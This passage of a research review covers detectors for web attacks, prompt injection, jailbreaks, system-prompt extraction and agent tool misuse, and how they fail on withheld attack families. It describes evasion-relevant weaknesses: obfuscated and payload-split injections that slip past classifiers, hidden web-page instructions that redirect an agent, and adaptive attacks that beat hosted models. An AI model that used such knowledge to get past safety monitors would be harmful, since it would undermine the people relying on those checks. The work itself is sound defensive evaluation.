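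### Path traversal and the luck of the training run

Nearly all of ModernBERT's confident misses come from path traversal. In the run behind the table, withholding that family from training raised the model's confident misses by 58.1 points, compared with 2.4 for command execution and 1.8 for cross-site scripting. Calibration error was less concentrated, rising by 0.488 on path traversal and by 0.132 on cross-site scripting, where the probabilities were inaccurate but not often below 0.05.

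Kisielewicz and colleagues then trained ModernBERT on the traversal fold ten times in all, with the same data and settings. The runs differed only in the random seed or in tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The share of held-out traversal attacks with a probability below 0.05 ranged from 37% to 60%. Three runs from the same seed gave 59%, 52% and 37%. On Log4Shell, the share ranged from 12% to 51% over seven runs.

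With traversal attacks withheld from training, all ten runs escalated at least 98.4% of the known attacks while escalating no more than 5% of benign traffic. An operator testing only on known attacks therefore could not have distinguished runs that did well on the withheld family from runs that did badly, and one run's result on that family is a weak guide to the next run's.

ModernBERT did worst on traversal requests in the plain "../" form, giving 76% of them a probability below 0.05, against 34% to 69% for the various encoded forms. The unusual encodings that attackers often use to disguise payloads therefore don't explain its failure on traversal. It also hadn't learned that "../" is harmless, because none of the harmless parameter values in its training data contained that string. More likely, it had learned the marks of the six known families and treated a request without them as harmless.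 The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but it fits what happened to the n-gram model.

The n-gram model appeared to cope with most new attack families mainly because the payload collection encodes certain characters that browsers rarely encode. An encoded parenthesis, for instance, appears in 67% to 100% of the payloads of four families, but in 0.2% of harmless requests and no traversal payloads. Within a 5% budget, the model escalated 88% of held-out cross-site scripting and 86% of held-out command execution. When the researchers decoded all the values and refitted the model, those figures fell to 15% and 14%. On traversal, which lacks the encoding quirk, the model's AUROC was 0.553. Decoding and refitting barely changed ModernBERT's results.

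Fine-tuned Laya did worse than ModernBERT on traversal, with an AUROC of 0.739 and 76% of the attacks scored below 0.05. Without fine-tuning, Laya had no confident misses on that family, but it ranked the attacks poorly. Within a 5% budget, it escalated 7% of held-out traversal attacks, hardly more than random selection would have.

### What the hold-out withholds from Jev and Clef

Jev is a commercial decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, promised calibrated probabilities with every answer. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, objected that no public test backed the promise. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, soon ran the model on 37 datasets. According to Kisielewicz and colleagues' summary of the results, Jev's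 probabilities were well calibrated when it chose among several options, but its yes-or-no probabilities, the kind a triage system would use, needed a tuned threshold. Clef, a competitor with public weights, adds a decision layer to a 27-billion-parameter language model. Cloudflare trained it on the Brier score and, in *Introducing Clef* (2026), presents it as a model for high-speed classification.

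Both models did well on web attacks. Their calibration errors rose by 0.019 and 0.026 on held-out families, which were small but statistically significant increases, and their AUROC was at least 0.993 for every family.

However, both are pretrained, so the hold-out is a weaker test for them than for ModernBERT. The hold-out doesn't affect decisions under a benign budget, because the map preserves the order of the scores and the threshold comes from harmless traffic. Jev's escalation rate for traversal is therefore the same whether traversal is held out or known. The rate measures how well Jev recognises traversal, regardless of where Jev learned to do so.

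Jev may well have learned from these same payloads, which are public. TypeSafe says it makes its own training data, and its chief executive has described the data as entirely synthetic. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested Jev on political science studies, notes that this would not rule out exposure, because text written by another model carries over what that model learned. Only a benchmark newer than Jev could rule it out.

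Kisielewicz and colleagues also tried to test a pretrained language model on a new attack family, using T0, which dates from before Log4Shell became public. The test would have been fair if T0 had recognised older attacks but missed Log4Shell. But T0 ranked cross-site scripting and SQL injection below harmless requests, with AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.23, so they dropped the test.

An operator who needs to catch path traversal can ignore where Jev learned about it, but that matters a lot for inferring from these results how Jev would score a kind of attack that nobody has yet described.

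### Attacks that reach the slow tier

For triage, the study let every scorer escalate up to 5% of harmless traffic. The table shows the percentage of each held-out attack family that the scorers escalated under that limit.

| Scorer | Cross-site scripting | Path traversal | Command execution | SQL injection | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98 | 56 | 98 | 94 | 82 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 94 | 32 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
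| n-gram model | 88 | 3 | 86 | 68 | 36 |
| Jev | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Clef | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Core Rule Set | 100 | 86 | 95 | 81 | 100 |
| Anomaly baseline | 63 | 46 | 56 | 55 | 60 |

To check whether traversal is simply a hard family, the researchers compared results on the same requests with traversal among the known families and with it withheld. Withholding it cut the share of traversal requests escalated from 99.8% to 55.4% for ModernBERT, from 99.3% to 31.1% for fine-tuned Laya, and from 97.3% to 2.1% for the n-gram model. The n-gram model's 2.1% is worse than escalating at random. This is the cleanest result in the study because only the training data, the map and the thresholds differ. The Core Rule Set, which has no training data, escalated 86% of traversal requests.

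A budget rule sent some of ModernBERT's confident misses to the slow tier. In the three main runs on the traversal fold, a 5% budget set the threshold at a probability between 0.023 and 0.031. Between 9% and 14% of held-out traversal requests scored below 0.05 but still went to the slow tier, because they scored higher than 95% of harmless traffic. A rule that closes everything below 0.05 would have missed them too.

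A detector that catches most attacks from a withheld family at a 5% budget can miss most of them at 0.1%. To set the threshold for the 0.1% budget, the researchers scored all 73,491 harmless requests available for calibration, because with 10,000 it would have depended on only the ten highest scores. At this budget, Jev still escalated 82% to 97% of each family, and Clef escalated 68% to 91%. For ModernBERT, they used one saved run, which happened to be the best of the ten on traversal. It escalated 81% of withheld traversal attacks at a 5% budget but only 6% at 0.1%. It still caught 94% of withheld command execution attacks at 0.1%, so an operator who had tried the smaller budget only on families like that one would have seen little reason not to adopt it.

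The study's conformal rule closes a request only if its score falls below two thresholds. The first is set so that about 5% of known attacks score below it, and the second so that about 1% of harmless requests score above it. With ModernBERT, the rule closed 1.2% of attacks from known families, within the 5% limit. That limit is not guaranteed for held-out families, where the rule closed 65% of traversal attacks, 43% of Log4Shell attacks and 11% of SQL injection attacks. With Clef it closed 9% of traversal attacks, and with Jev it closed at most 2.5% of any family.

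ModernBERT and Jev separated the known attacks cleanly from harmless traffic on every fold. When a detector does this, the threshold set on harmless requests is the lower of the two, and it alone determines what the conformal rule closes. The rule then closes exactly the requests that a 1% budget would leave unescalated. For example, ModernBERT escalated 35% of held-out traversal at a 1% budget, and its conformal rule closed the other 65%. The 5% limit on missed attacks, which is the reason for using a conformal rule, therefore had no effect on ModernBERT's decisions.

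Kisielewicz and colleagues projected these rates onto a service with ten million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is a path traversal attack.

| Under the conformal rule, per day | ModernBERT | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed, of 10,000 | 6,509 | 248 |
| Requests sent to the slow tier | 99,261 | 60,507 |
| Harmless requests that raise an alert | 2,664 | 30,969 |

The operator sees the last two rows every day but never sees the first. On those two rows alone, ModernBERT needs more slow-tier work but raises less than a tenth as many false alarms, so a team tired of false alarms could reasonably prefer it.

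Screening that much traffic would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev at the published price and about $614,000 with Clef. A cheap first stage that forwards only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev would reduce the cost, but Jev would miss any attack that the first stage didn't forward. With the n-gram model as the first stage, the combination escalated 19% of held-out traversal attacks, and with ModernBERT 79%, compared with 99% for Jev alone. With the Core Rule Set, it escalated at least 89% of every held-out family.

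### Attempts to repair the detectors

Because Platt scaling turns moderate scores into confident predictions of "harmless", the researchers also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a flexible step function instead of a fixed curve. Wherever the new map was still calibrated on the known families, the supervised detectors gave 20% to 33% of held-out attacks a probability of attack below 0.05. The odds formula predicts this result, because all these maps are fitted to the same known attacks.

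Averaging the probabilities of all the ModernBERT runs helped only partly. Ensembles were the most robust method in the image experiments of Ovadia and colleagues. Here, the ensemble escalated 98% of Log4Shell but only 75% of held-out traversal, less than the best single runs did, and it gave 38% of the traversal a probability below 0.05. Averaging keeps the operator from depending on one unlucky run, but it can't make up for patterns that none of the runs learned.

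Another idea is to escalate cases on which a scorer is inconsistent. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked each decision model four differently worded yes-or-no questions and escalated a request if either its score or the spread of the four answers was high, while still escalating 5% of harmless traffic in total. Every model caught fewer attacks this way than with the score alone. Clef caught 8 new attacks but missed 79 it had caught before, and the smaller Clef-flash caught 29 new ones but missed 1,018. For nearly every model, the answers varied more on harmless requests than on held-out attacks, so escalating on spread tended to pick out harmless requests instead of attacks. Combining two different scorers in the same way did not significantly improve on the better one alone.

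A novelty score was slightly more useful. It measures how far a request lies, in ModernBERT's internal representation, from the centres of harmless traffic and of each known family. As a second signal within the same budget, it raised the saved run's escalation of traversal from 81% to 87%, lowered that of Log4Shell from 96% to 92%, and left the others about the same. On its own, it caught 83% of traversal but only 43% of command execution and 22% of Shellshock, an older attack on a command-line program. Some new attacks are evidently not unusual by this measure, and an operator can't know in advance whether the next family will be unusual.

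### Recent exploits and their benign twins

Payload collections are old, so Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested the detectors on recent attacks. They started with templates from Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner, which describe how to test for particular vulnerabilities. They converted the templates for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 and 2026 into 423 exploits. With thresholds that allowed 5% of benign traffic to be escalated, Jev escalated 98% of the exploits, Clef 97%, ModernBERT 68% and the Core Rule Set 66%.

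These figures are hard to interpret because a scanner's requests differ from ordinary browsing in many ways besides the attack. They go to administrative pages and contain random strings and odd host names, and a scorer could flag them for any of those reasons. To test whether the attack itself raised the score, the researchers took 62 exploit requests and made a benign version of each, replacing only the attack with a legitimate value, such as a user name or a search term.

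They also trained ModernBERT and the n-gram model a second time, adding 2,190 older exploits from 2015 to 2024 to the seven families, as many security teams would to prepare for new exploits. For comparison, they did the same with the format control, whose input leaves out parameter values and therefore any attack placed in them.

| Scorer | Recent exploits escalated (%) | 62 exploit requests escalated (%) | Their benign twins escalated (%) |
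|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 98 | 100 | 37 |
| Clef | 97 | 98 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 84 | 2 |
| Core Rule Set | 66 | 74 | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| n-gram model | 41 | 39 | 3 |
| ModernBERT, with older exploits | 99 | 100 | 89 |
| n-gram model, with older exploits | 94 | 87 | 52 |
| Format control, with older exploits | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The detectors trained on older exploits had largely learned what a scanner's requests look like. This training greatly improves the results in the first column, where ModernBERT overtakes Jev, but ModernBERT then escalates 89% of requests that contain no attack. The format control, which cannot read parameter values, does nearly as well on the exploits. In one group of exploits, the attacker tricks the server into contacting another address, and the n-gram model had learned to recognize the domain name that the researchers' conversion inserted there.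 When they changed that address to the request's own host, the model's escalation rate for the group fell from 94% to 63%.

Jev's 37% has a different cause: its threshold was set on browsing traffic and was too low for harmless requests that look like a scanner's. Jev still scored each of the exploit requests above its own twin. The problem is a change in f₀, the scores of harmless traffic, and it inflates Jev's headline figure. Subtracting the twins' rate from the exploits' rate leaves 63 points for Jev, 73 for the Core Rule Set and 82 for Qwen2.5-7B.

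Nine of the exploits provide a small test of whether Jev detects only attacks that were in its training data. They come from a later snapshot of the scanner's templates and exploit vulnerabilities that the US vulnerability database published after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, and Clef escalated four of the five that postdate its own release. With only nine exploits, the 95% interval for Jev's escalation rate extends down to 66%. All nine also belong to familiar classes of attack, so they are new instances rather than new families.

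Both models did worst on authentication bypasses, which let an attacker in without a valid login. Each escalated 86% of the 35 in the test, and their conformal rules closed 23% (Jev) and 47% (Clef). Many of the exploits that Jev's rule closed look like ordinary use, such as a request to reset a password. Whether such a request is an attack depends on the state of the application, which the text of the request does not show and calibration cannot supply.

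### The same scorers on other harmless traffic

Much of the contrast between hosted and supervised models depends on which harmless traffic the study used. Kisielewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment on a dataset from the 2007 ECML/PKDD competition, whose harmless requests are synthetic. On this dataset, ModernBERT escalated at least 83% of every held-out family, while Jev escalated as little as 10% of one family. Jev gave 91.8% of the harmless requests a probability above 0.5, compared with 0.6% of the real browsing requests.

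The dataset explains a good deal of this reversal. In four of the six families, at least 70% of the attacks contain several encoded spaces in a row. Almost no harmless requests do, so a detector trained on some families can use this pattern to spot the others. The harmless requests also contain a lot of noise that looks like an attack, and 12% of them include an encoded quotation mark. The researchers sensibly draw their conclusions from the browsing data, but an operator whose own traffic is full of odd strings might get results closer to the 2007 ones. Even in the browsing data, Jev's escalation rate varied widely between hosts. Of the 21 hosts with at least 50 test requests, 11 had no requests escalated, while one had 88% escalated because its software regularly sends a stray pair of brackets.

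Using a third source of harmless traffic, synthetic requests to a single web shop, moved the results back toward those of the main experiment. Jev and Clef escalated nearly everything. ModernBERT showed a milder form of the same weakness, escalating 83% of held-out traversal attacks and giving 25% of them a probability below 0.05.

A hosted model's probabilities can also change when the vendor updates it. During the study, TypeSafe replaced the default version of Jev. The new version detected held-out traversal attacks about as well as the old one, escalating 98.4% of them compared with 99.3%, and both escalated the same share of harmless traffic. But on 500 fixed requests that the researchers sent every week, the probabilities moved by 0.067 on average, and 19 of the 500 crossed 0.5. An operator who used a probability threshold would have had to reset it.

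### How far the results reach

Three main families is a small sample, and the results differ widely among them. Averaged over its main runs, ModernBERT confidently missed 56% of held-out traversal and 3% of held-out cross-site scripting. The rate for an eighth family could fall between those figures or outside them, so the average rise of about 20 points is not a forecast. The study does establish that a detector can be nearly perfect on six families and confidently miss more than half of a seventh.

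All the requests in the main test are constructed. Each carries one payload in one parameter of a request recorded for another purpose, so a traversal payload may sit in a search field where it could do nothing. Real attackers often send sequences of requests with their own headers. The known-family results are also somewhat inflated because variants of one payload can appear in both the training and the test data, which widens the gap to held-out families. This overlap cannot explain the traversal result, though, because the detectors caught so few traversal attacks once that family was withheld from training.

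The supervised detectors were all small models. None fine-tuned on the known families was as large as Clef, so the study doesn't show whether a larger model would have done better. Fine-tuned Laya, the largest of the three, had the most confident misses, but it was trained only once per family, and ModernBERT's results varied enough across ten runs that a single run could be misleading.

The attacks in these tests do not adapt to the scorer. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker can get a substantial share of held-out attacks past even the hosted models, so the escalation rates above are better read as upper limits.

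## Prompt and log detectors tested on withheld attack types or data sources

Tests on chatbot prompts and system logs cover many more datasets than the tests on web requests, but their results range from almost perfect to little better than guessing when an attack type or data source is withheld from training. Of five such studies from 2026, only one, on logs, measured calibration, while the other four reported accuracy or ranking.

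### Withholding a whole dataset

Developers of prompt detectors usually pool public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, train on most of the pool and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares this practice with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which tests a detector on each dataset after training it on all the others. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and indirect prompt injections. The detector is a linear probe (a logistic regression) on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

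The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with the test dataset withheld from training. With three other language models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The withheld-dataset figures also depend on how high or low each probe's scores run overall, because a different probe scores each withheld dataset and the pooled AUROC compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe's scores all run low, the pooled AUROC falls even when that probe ranks its own test set well. Within the datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

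Part of the problem is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin merged two similar datasets for testing, and of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts. Anything that identifies one of these 11 datasets also reveals the label. A probe can therefore score very well without learning anything about attacks, for example by learning that text laid out like Enron's emails is harmless. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset from the activations was right 89% of the time, when guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell on a collection that is half attacks and half harmless prompts, from 94.5% on the collection's own test split to 69.1% with the whole collection withheld.

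To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns them into a much larger set of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The coefficient retention of feature j is

r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets

where w_j is the weight that the probe gives the feature. If retention is close to 1, the weight stays about the same whichever dataset is missing. If it is close to 0 or negative, the feature's weight came from a single dataset. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the half-and-half collection was missing. Counting retention below 0.5 as a shortcut, Fomin found 14 shortcuts among the 50 features with the largest weights. Six of them were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so a simple comparison of activity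 would have passed them as good attack features. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and goes from 14% of the features at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts, AUROC changed by 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

None of seven standard fixes closed the gap either. The fixes included reweighting the datasets, balancing the classes and training the detector so that a second model could not tell which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on withheld datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify datasets, which lowered accuracy on one set of injections by 34 points and raised it on another by 21. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that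 identify datasets evidently also carry information about attacks, so a developer can't delete them without affecting detection.

Fomin reports no calibration error or Brier score, but the best cut-offs show that the probabilities were far off. F1, a common summary of precision and recall, is twice the number of attacks flagged, divided by the sum of all attacks and all flagged cases. Lowering the cut-off raises F1 only if the share of attacks among the newly flagged cases is more than half the resulting F1. Across all the withheld datasets, F1 peaked at 0.848, with a cut-off of 0.01. So at least 42% of the cases scored a little above 0.01 must have been attacks, compared with the 1% or 2% expected from a calibrated scorer.

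### Changing the attacks and the harmless prompts together

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on only 694 prompts from three datasets and tested them on three outside collections. The first combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second combines prompt injections with harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The third is a larger injection benchmark. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the share of attacks detected when 5% of harmless prompts raise a false alarm.

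| Detector | Familiar prompts | Harmful requests | Injections and lookalikes | Injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned text model | 0.98, 96% | 0.87, 58% | 0.83, 35% | 0.84, 31% |
| Word frequencies | 0.90, 62% | 0.67, 28% | 0.92, 54% | 0.74, 15% |
| Word frequencies and warning signs | 0.92, 64% | 0.74, 27% | 0.78, 5% | 0.67, 8% |

The warning signs are hand-written flags for phrases such as references to the system prompt. They helped slightly on familiar prompts but cut detection from 54% to 5% when the test included lookalikes, presumably because these harmless prompts set off the same flags. An operator who compared the detectors only on familiar prompts would have kept the flags. Results also varied with the training sample. DeBERTa, another fine-tuned text model, detected an average of 60% of the injections among lookalikes, with a standard deviation of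 37 points across three training samples.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains the weak detection at strict false-alarm limits, though they note that they did not measure calibration. Poor calibration can't explain the percentages in the table, because those come from each test set's own curve of detections against false alarms, which depends only on the order of the scores. The detectors give too many harmless prompts the highest scores, which is a failure of retrieval.

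Score values mattered when each cut-off was set on familiar prompts and then applied to unfamiliar ones. On the injection benchmark, RoBERTa ranked prompts better than a simpler model based on sentence embeddings (AUROC 0.84 against 0.80), but its F1, averaged over the two classes, was lower (0.64 against 0.72).

### Withholding an attack type

A withheld dataset may closely resemble others still in the training data, so Fomin also withheld whole attack categories. Detection of harmful requests, which come from two datasets, fell from 71% with one withheld to 45% with both withheld. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, withholding the whole category lowered detection by only about one point more than withholding a single dataset, so the other datasets in those categories had evidently helped little. Detection on one set of email injections rose by 10 points when the other injection datasets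 were also withheld.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts designed to keep a classifier from relying on an instruction's position or on typical attack words. Most of the prompts consist of a task, a quoted document and an instruction inserted either inside the document or after it. In both places, a request to reveal the system prompt counts as an attack and a request to correct a due date counts as harmless, so position alone is almost useless for classification. Harmless prompts also contain typical attack words such as "override". Akhi then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

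On a random split, the model classified every test prompt correctly. This test was very easy because 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. With three attack types withheld, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt an attack.

Detection rates differed widely among the three types. The model detected 88% of payload-splitting attacks, which divide an instruction between two variables, but only 18% of obfuscated attacks, which hide the instruction in an encoding such as base64 or in reversed text. The third type, attacks in other languages, had only eight examples. The model detected every attack of the known types in the test. The overall accuracy therefore depends largely on how many obfuscated prompts Akhi put in the test, and is a poor guide to what an operator would see. Akhi measured only accuracy and F1, at a threshold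 of 0.5. These measures can't show whether the missed attacks still scored higher than most harmless prompts, in which case a lower threshold would have caught them.

Neither more training prompts of the known types nor a larger version of the model consistently improved results. Adding just 24 obfuscated and payload-splitting attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 67% to 96.5% on a set made up of the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts. Akhi then wrote more prompts with unfamiliar encodings, half of them harmless. Training with the 24 examples raised detection of the encoded attacks from 23% to 96%, but lowered the share of harmless encoded prompts classified correctly from 92% to 9%. None of the harmless training prompts were encoded, so the model learned to treat encoding itself as an attack.

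### A detector that hardly noticed the change

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, obtained almost the opposite result. Their detector, AdvGuard, is designed to detect users trying to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. When a group of linked queries stands out statistically, a neural network classifies the group. The researchers withheld each of four published attack methods from training in turn. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false positives on roughly a thousand groups of harmless queries per test.

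One of the four attack families paraphrases requests, one optimises them mathematically, one uses a trained agent and one mutates existing prompts at random. All four work by sending many variations on a request. The network's only inputs are how similar the linked queries are and how the links are arranged. It receives no text, so a withheld family may produce inputs much like those from the other three.

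The harmless queries also make the test less demanding than it could be. The researchers divided one pool of them into training, validation and test sets, so the test queries are new but come from the same sources as the training queries. If the harmless groups differ from the attack groups in some incidental way, such as how similar their queries typically are, that difference would help the network on every withheld family. Nayan and colleagues tested a network that used similarity figures but no links on other collections of attacks. It averaged 40% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for the full network. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the full network relies on similarity alone, because guessing would get 50% on two equally common classes, and a baseline that does worse may just have been badly trained.

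The withheld-family result also calls for caution because AdvGuard did worse on familiar attacks in a more realistic test. When the researchers mixed one attack method at a time into nine times as many harmless queries, recall ranged from 91% to 100%. A detector is unlikely to be better at attacks it was never trained on, so the withheld-family test, with its ready-made groups and classes of equal size, was probably easier. With all four methods mixed into real chatbot conversations, AdvGuard caught 98% of the attack queries but flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones. The study reports only decisions at fixed cut-offs, so it doesn't show whether AdvGuard's probabilities are calibrated.

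### Calibration on an unfamiliar log source

In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) did measure the calibration of a decision model of the same name, which has three billion parameters and reads system logs. Its main task is to find anomalies, which in these logs are mostly faults and not attacks, but the statistical problem is the same because both are rare cases in data from a source the model was not trained on. They trained the model on logs from three supercomputers and kept logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, out of training, calibration and model selection. Log loss in the table is the average of −log(probability given to the true answer), which penalises confident errors heavily.

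| Log source | F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Spirit | 0.88 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| Thunderbird | 0.88 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| HDFS (withheld) | 0.43 | 0.021 | 0.205 |

Lev-3B had an ECE of 0.021 on HDFS, yet it gave 2,105 anomalous sessions an anomaly probability of 0.1 or less. It gave only 84 normal sessions a probability of 0.9 or more. The paper does not report the number of anomalies, but its results for a constant forecast imply that about 2.9% of the 115,013 sessions, or roughly 3,370, were anomalous. Lev-3B therefore confidently missed about 62% of the anomalies. These misses can add at most 2,105/115,013, or 0.018, to the pooled ECE, by a bound that Biswas proved for prompt-injection detectors.

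Log loss is a better warning sign. Giving every session a probability of 2.9%, without looking at the logs, would have produced a log loss of 0.132, well below Lev-3B's 0.205. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would know the 2.9% in advance, but it shows how much the confident errors raised the loss. Temperature scaling fitted on other logs lowered the loss to 0.124 and cut confident false alarms from 84 to 1, but still left 1,912 confident misses.

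Ranking got worse as well as calibration, with an AUROC of only 0.75 on HDFS. Training on a wide variety of other log questions improved the ranking at the top of the queue, raising AUPRC from 0.25 to 0.41, but did not change AUROC. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Jev, the hosted model that did so well on web attacks, had the opposite problem from Lev-3B on HDFS. Its ECE was 0.61, with 6,509 confident false alarms and 84 confident misses. An operator using Lev-3B would see few alerts and miss most of the anomalies, whereas Jev would fill the alert queue with normal sessions.

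Betthauser and colleagues also tested Lev-3B on identifying the attack technique in a log from 130 possibilities. Calibration was poor on both familiar log types (ECE 0.31) and 18 withheld types (ECE 0.28). Lev-3B gave 70 answers on withheld types with at least 90% confidence, and 26 of them were wrong. The task assumes an attack has taken place, so it does not test whether the model can tell attacks from harmless activity.

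### Why the studies disagree

Training and testing on the same kind of harmless data helps to explain AdvGuard's lack of false positives, but it does not ensure that a detector catches new attacks. When Fomin withheld an attack-only dataset, all the harmless datasets stayed in training, yet the probe missed 57% of the attacks in one such dataset and 44% in another. The web detectors that missed path traversal were also trained on harmless requests from the same source as those in the test.

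The distance between a withheld family and the known ones explains more, provided it is measured in the detector's inputs. AdvGuard's four attack methods differ in their wording, which its network never receives. DeBERTa's results of 88% on payload splitting and 18% on base64 fit this explanation, because only payload splitting leaves the words of an attack readable.

The technique-naming task gives a rough check on whether withheld attack families are simply harder. On withheld log types, a version of Lev-3B named the technique correctly for 44% of attacks when that technique had ten or more real training examples, and for 11% when it had none. Jev, which was not trained on this data, scored 24% and 22% on the same two groups, so the techniques without examples were not much harder in themselves.

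But distance is hard to judge from a family's name. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, and Fomin's probe detected 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was withheld. Detection rates differed more within categories than between them.

The results also depend on how a researcher defines a family. Akhi counted all encoded attacks as one type, and the model detected 18% of them when that type was withheld. In another run, the added training examples used only two of the five encodings, and the model detected every test attack that used the other three. If Akhi had counted each encoding as a separate family, the same model could have scored perfectly on withheld families.

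## An agent risk scorer tested on withheld indirect prompt injection

An AI agent may send an email because its user asked it to, or because a web page it read contained hidden instructions, and the call to the email tool can look the same in both cases. A risk scorer for agents therefore needs information beyond the call itself, such as where the agent got the address. Zhang and colleagues built STARS to use such information. They kept one attack family, indirect prompt injection, out of tuning and measured both ranking and calibration on it. Most of the studies of prompt detectors did not measure both.

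### A static score, a contextual score and their fusion

STARS works with "skills", the installable tools that extend an agent. Its static score depends only on the skill, so an operator can compute it before any agent uses the skill. The score gives permission to run code or query a database a weight of 1.00, compared with 0.65 for reading or writing files, 0.63 for network access and 0.24 for email. Skills from unverified sources also score higher. STARS caps the static score at 0.40.

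The contextual score applies to one particular call. It comes from hand-written rules, not a trained model, and combines five signals. The agent's earlier steps have the largest weight (0.39), followed by the trustworthiness of the content's source (0.30) and the flow of untrusted content into the call (0.15). Signs of intent in the user's request and the sensitivity of the call's arguments make up the rest.

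These rules make the hold-out weaker than it would be for a trained detector. No indirect prompt injection data went into tuning, but a rule that tracks untrusted content into a tool call nearly describes the attack. The designers clearly had this attack in mind, so the test can't show how STARS would score an attack nobody had thought of.

The third score, fusion, is a weighted average of the static score (weight 0.55) and the contextual score (weight 0.45), after both are rescaled so that most calls fall between 0 and 1. Most contextual scores lie between 0 and 0.32 before rescaling, so a contextual score of 0.16 becomes 0.50. Zhang and colleagues call the result a calibrated fusion policy, meaning that they tuned the weights and cut-offs on validation data, which is different from fitting a recalibration map to observed attack frequencies.

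### How SIA-Bench defines risk

Zhang and colleagues also built the benchmark, SIA-Bench, which has 3,000 records. Each contains a user request, a skill, the context in which the agent would call it, and a label of allow, escalate or block. They withheld 450 indirect prompt injection records for testing, including both harmless and malicious calls. A second test set of 450 records contains the kinds of case the scorer was trained on.

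The scorers have to predict a risk target between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues converted the votes for allow, escalate or block into a number, which makes up 65% of the target. The other 35% comes from a heuristic that moves the target up or down within the range for its label. On the validation data, the targets average 0.04 for allowed calls, 0.49 for escalated ones and 0.94 for blocked ones. The targets correlate with the numbers derived from the votes at 0.999 or higher on every split, so the "continuous" target contains little more information than a three-level label.

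A call that deserves escalation has a target of about 0.49 whether or not it is an attack, so a calibrated score on SIA-Bench matches judgments about the right response rather than the probability of an attack.

STARS's evaluation uses ECE and weighted absolute error, which can give different results. Weighted absolute error measures how far each score is from its own target, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel as they can in ECE. Suppose two calls both score 0.5 and their targets are 0.04 and 0.94. The average target is 0.49, so the calibration gap is only 0.01, but the average absolute error is 0.45.

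### Retrieval on familiar and withheld cases

The table gives AUPRC for high-risk calls, the number of high-risk calls among the 45 highest-scoring calls (10% of each set), and ECE. Fractional counts result from tied scores.

| Scorer | Familiar: AUPRC | Top 45 | ECE | Withheld: AUPRC | Top 45 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every call | 0.169 | 7.6 | 0.321 | 0.364 | 16.4 | 0.438 |
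| Static | 0.188 | 9.3 | 0.149 | 0.339 | 3.8 | 0.298 |
| Request text only | 0.189 | 5 | 0.217 | 0.399 | 18 | 0.304 |
| Contextual | 0.195 | 8 | 0.216 | 0.405 | 24 | 0.289 |
| Fusion | 0.204 | 9 | 0.277 | 0.439 | 25 | 0.298 |

Fusion's AUPRC more than doubles from the familiar set to the withheld one, but its overall ranking is no better there. A scorer that ranks at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of high-risk cases, which is 16.9% in the familiar set and 36.4% in the withheld one. Fusion's AUPRC is about 1.21 times the random scorer's on both sets. The contextual scorer's is 1.15 times the random scorer's on the familiar set and 1.11 times on the withheld one.

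The results are better at the top of the queue. In the top 45 calls from the withheld set, the contextual scorer found 24 high-risk calls, and a version that used only the text of the request found 18. Random selection would find about 16, and would find 24 or more only about 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that context helps with this family, but many records in SIA-Bench are mutated variants of others, so its 450 records carry less information than 450 independent ones would. On the familiar set, none of the scorers clearly beats random selection in the top 45.

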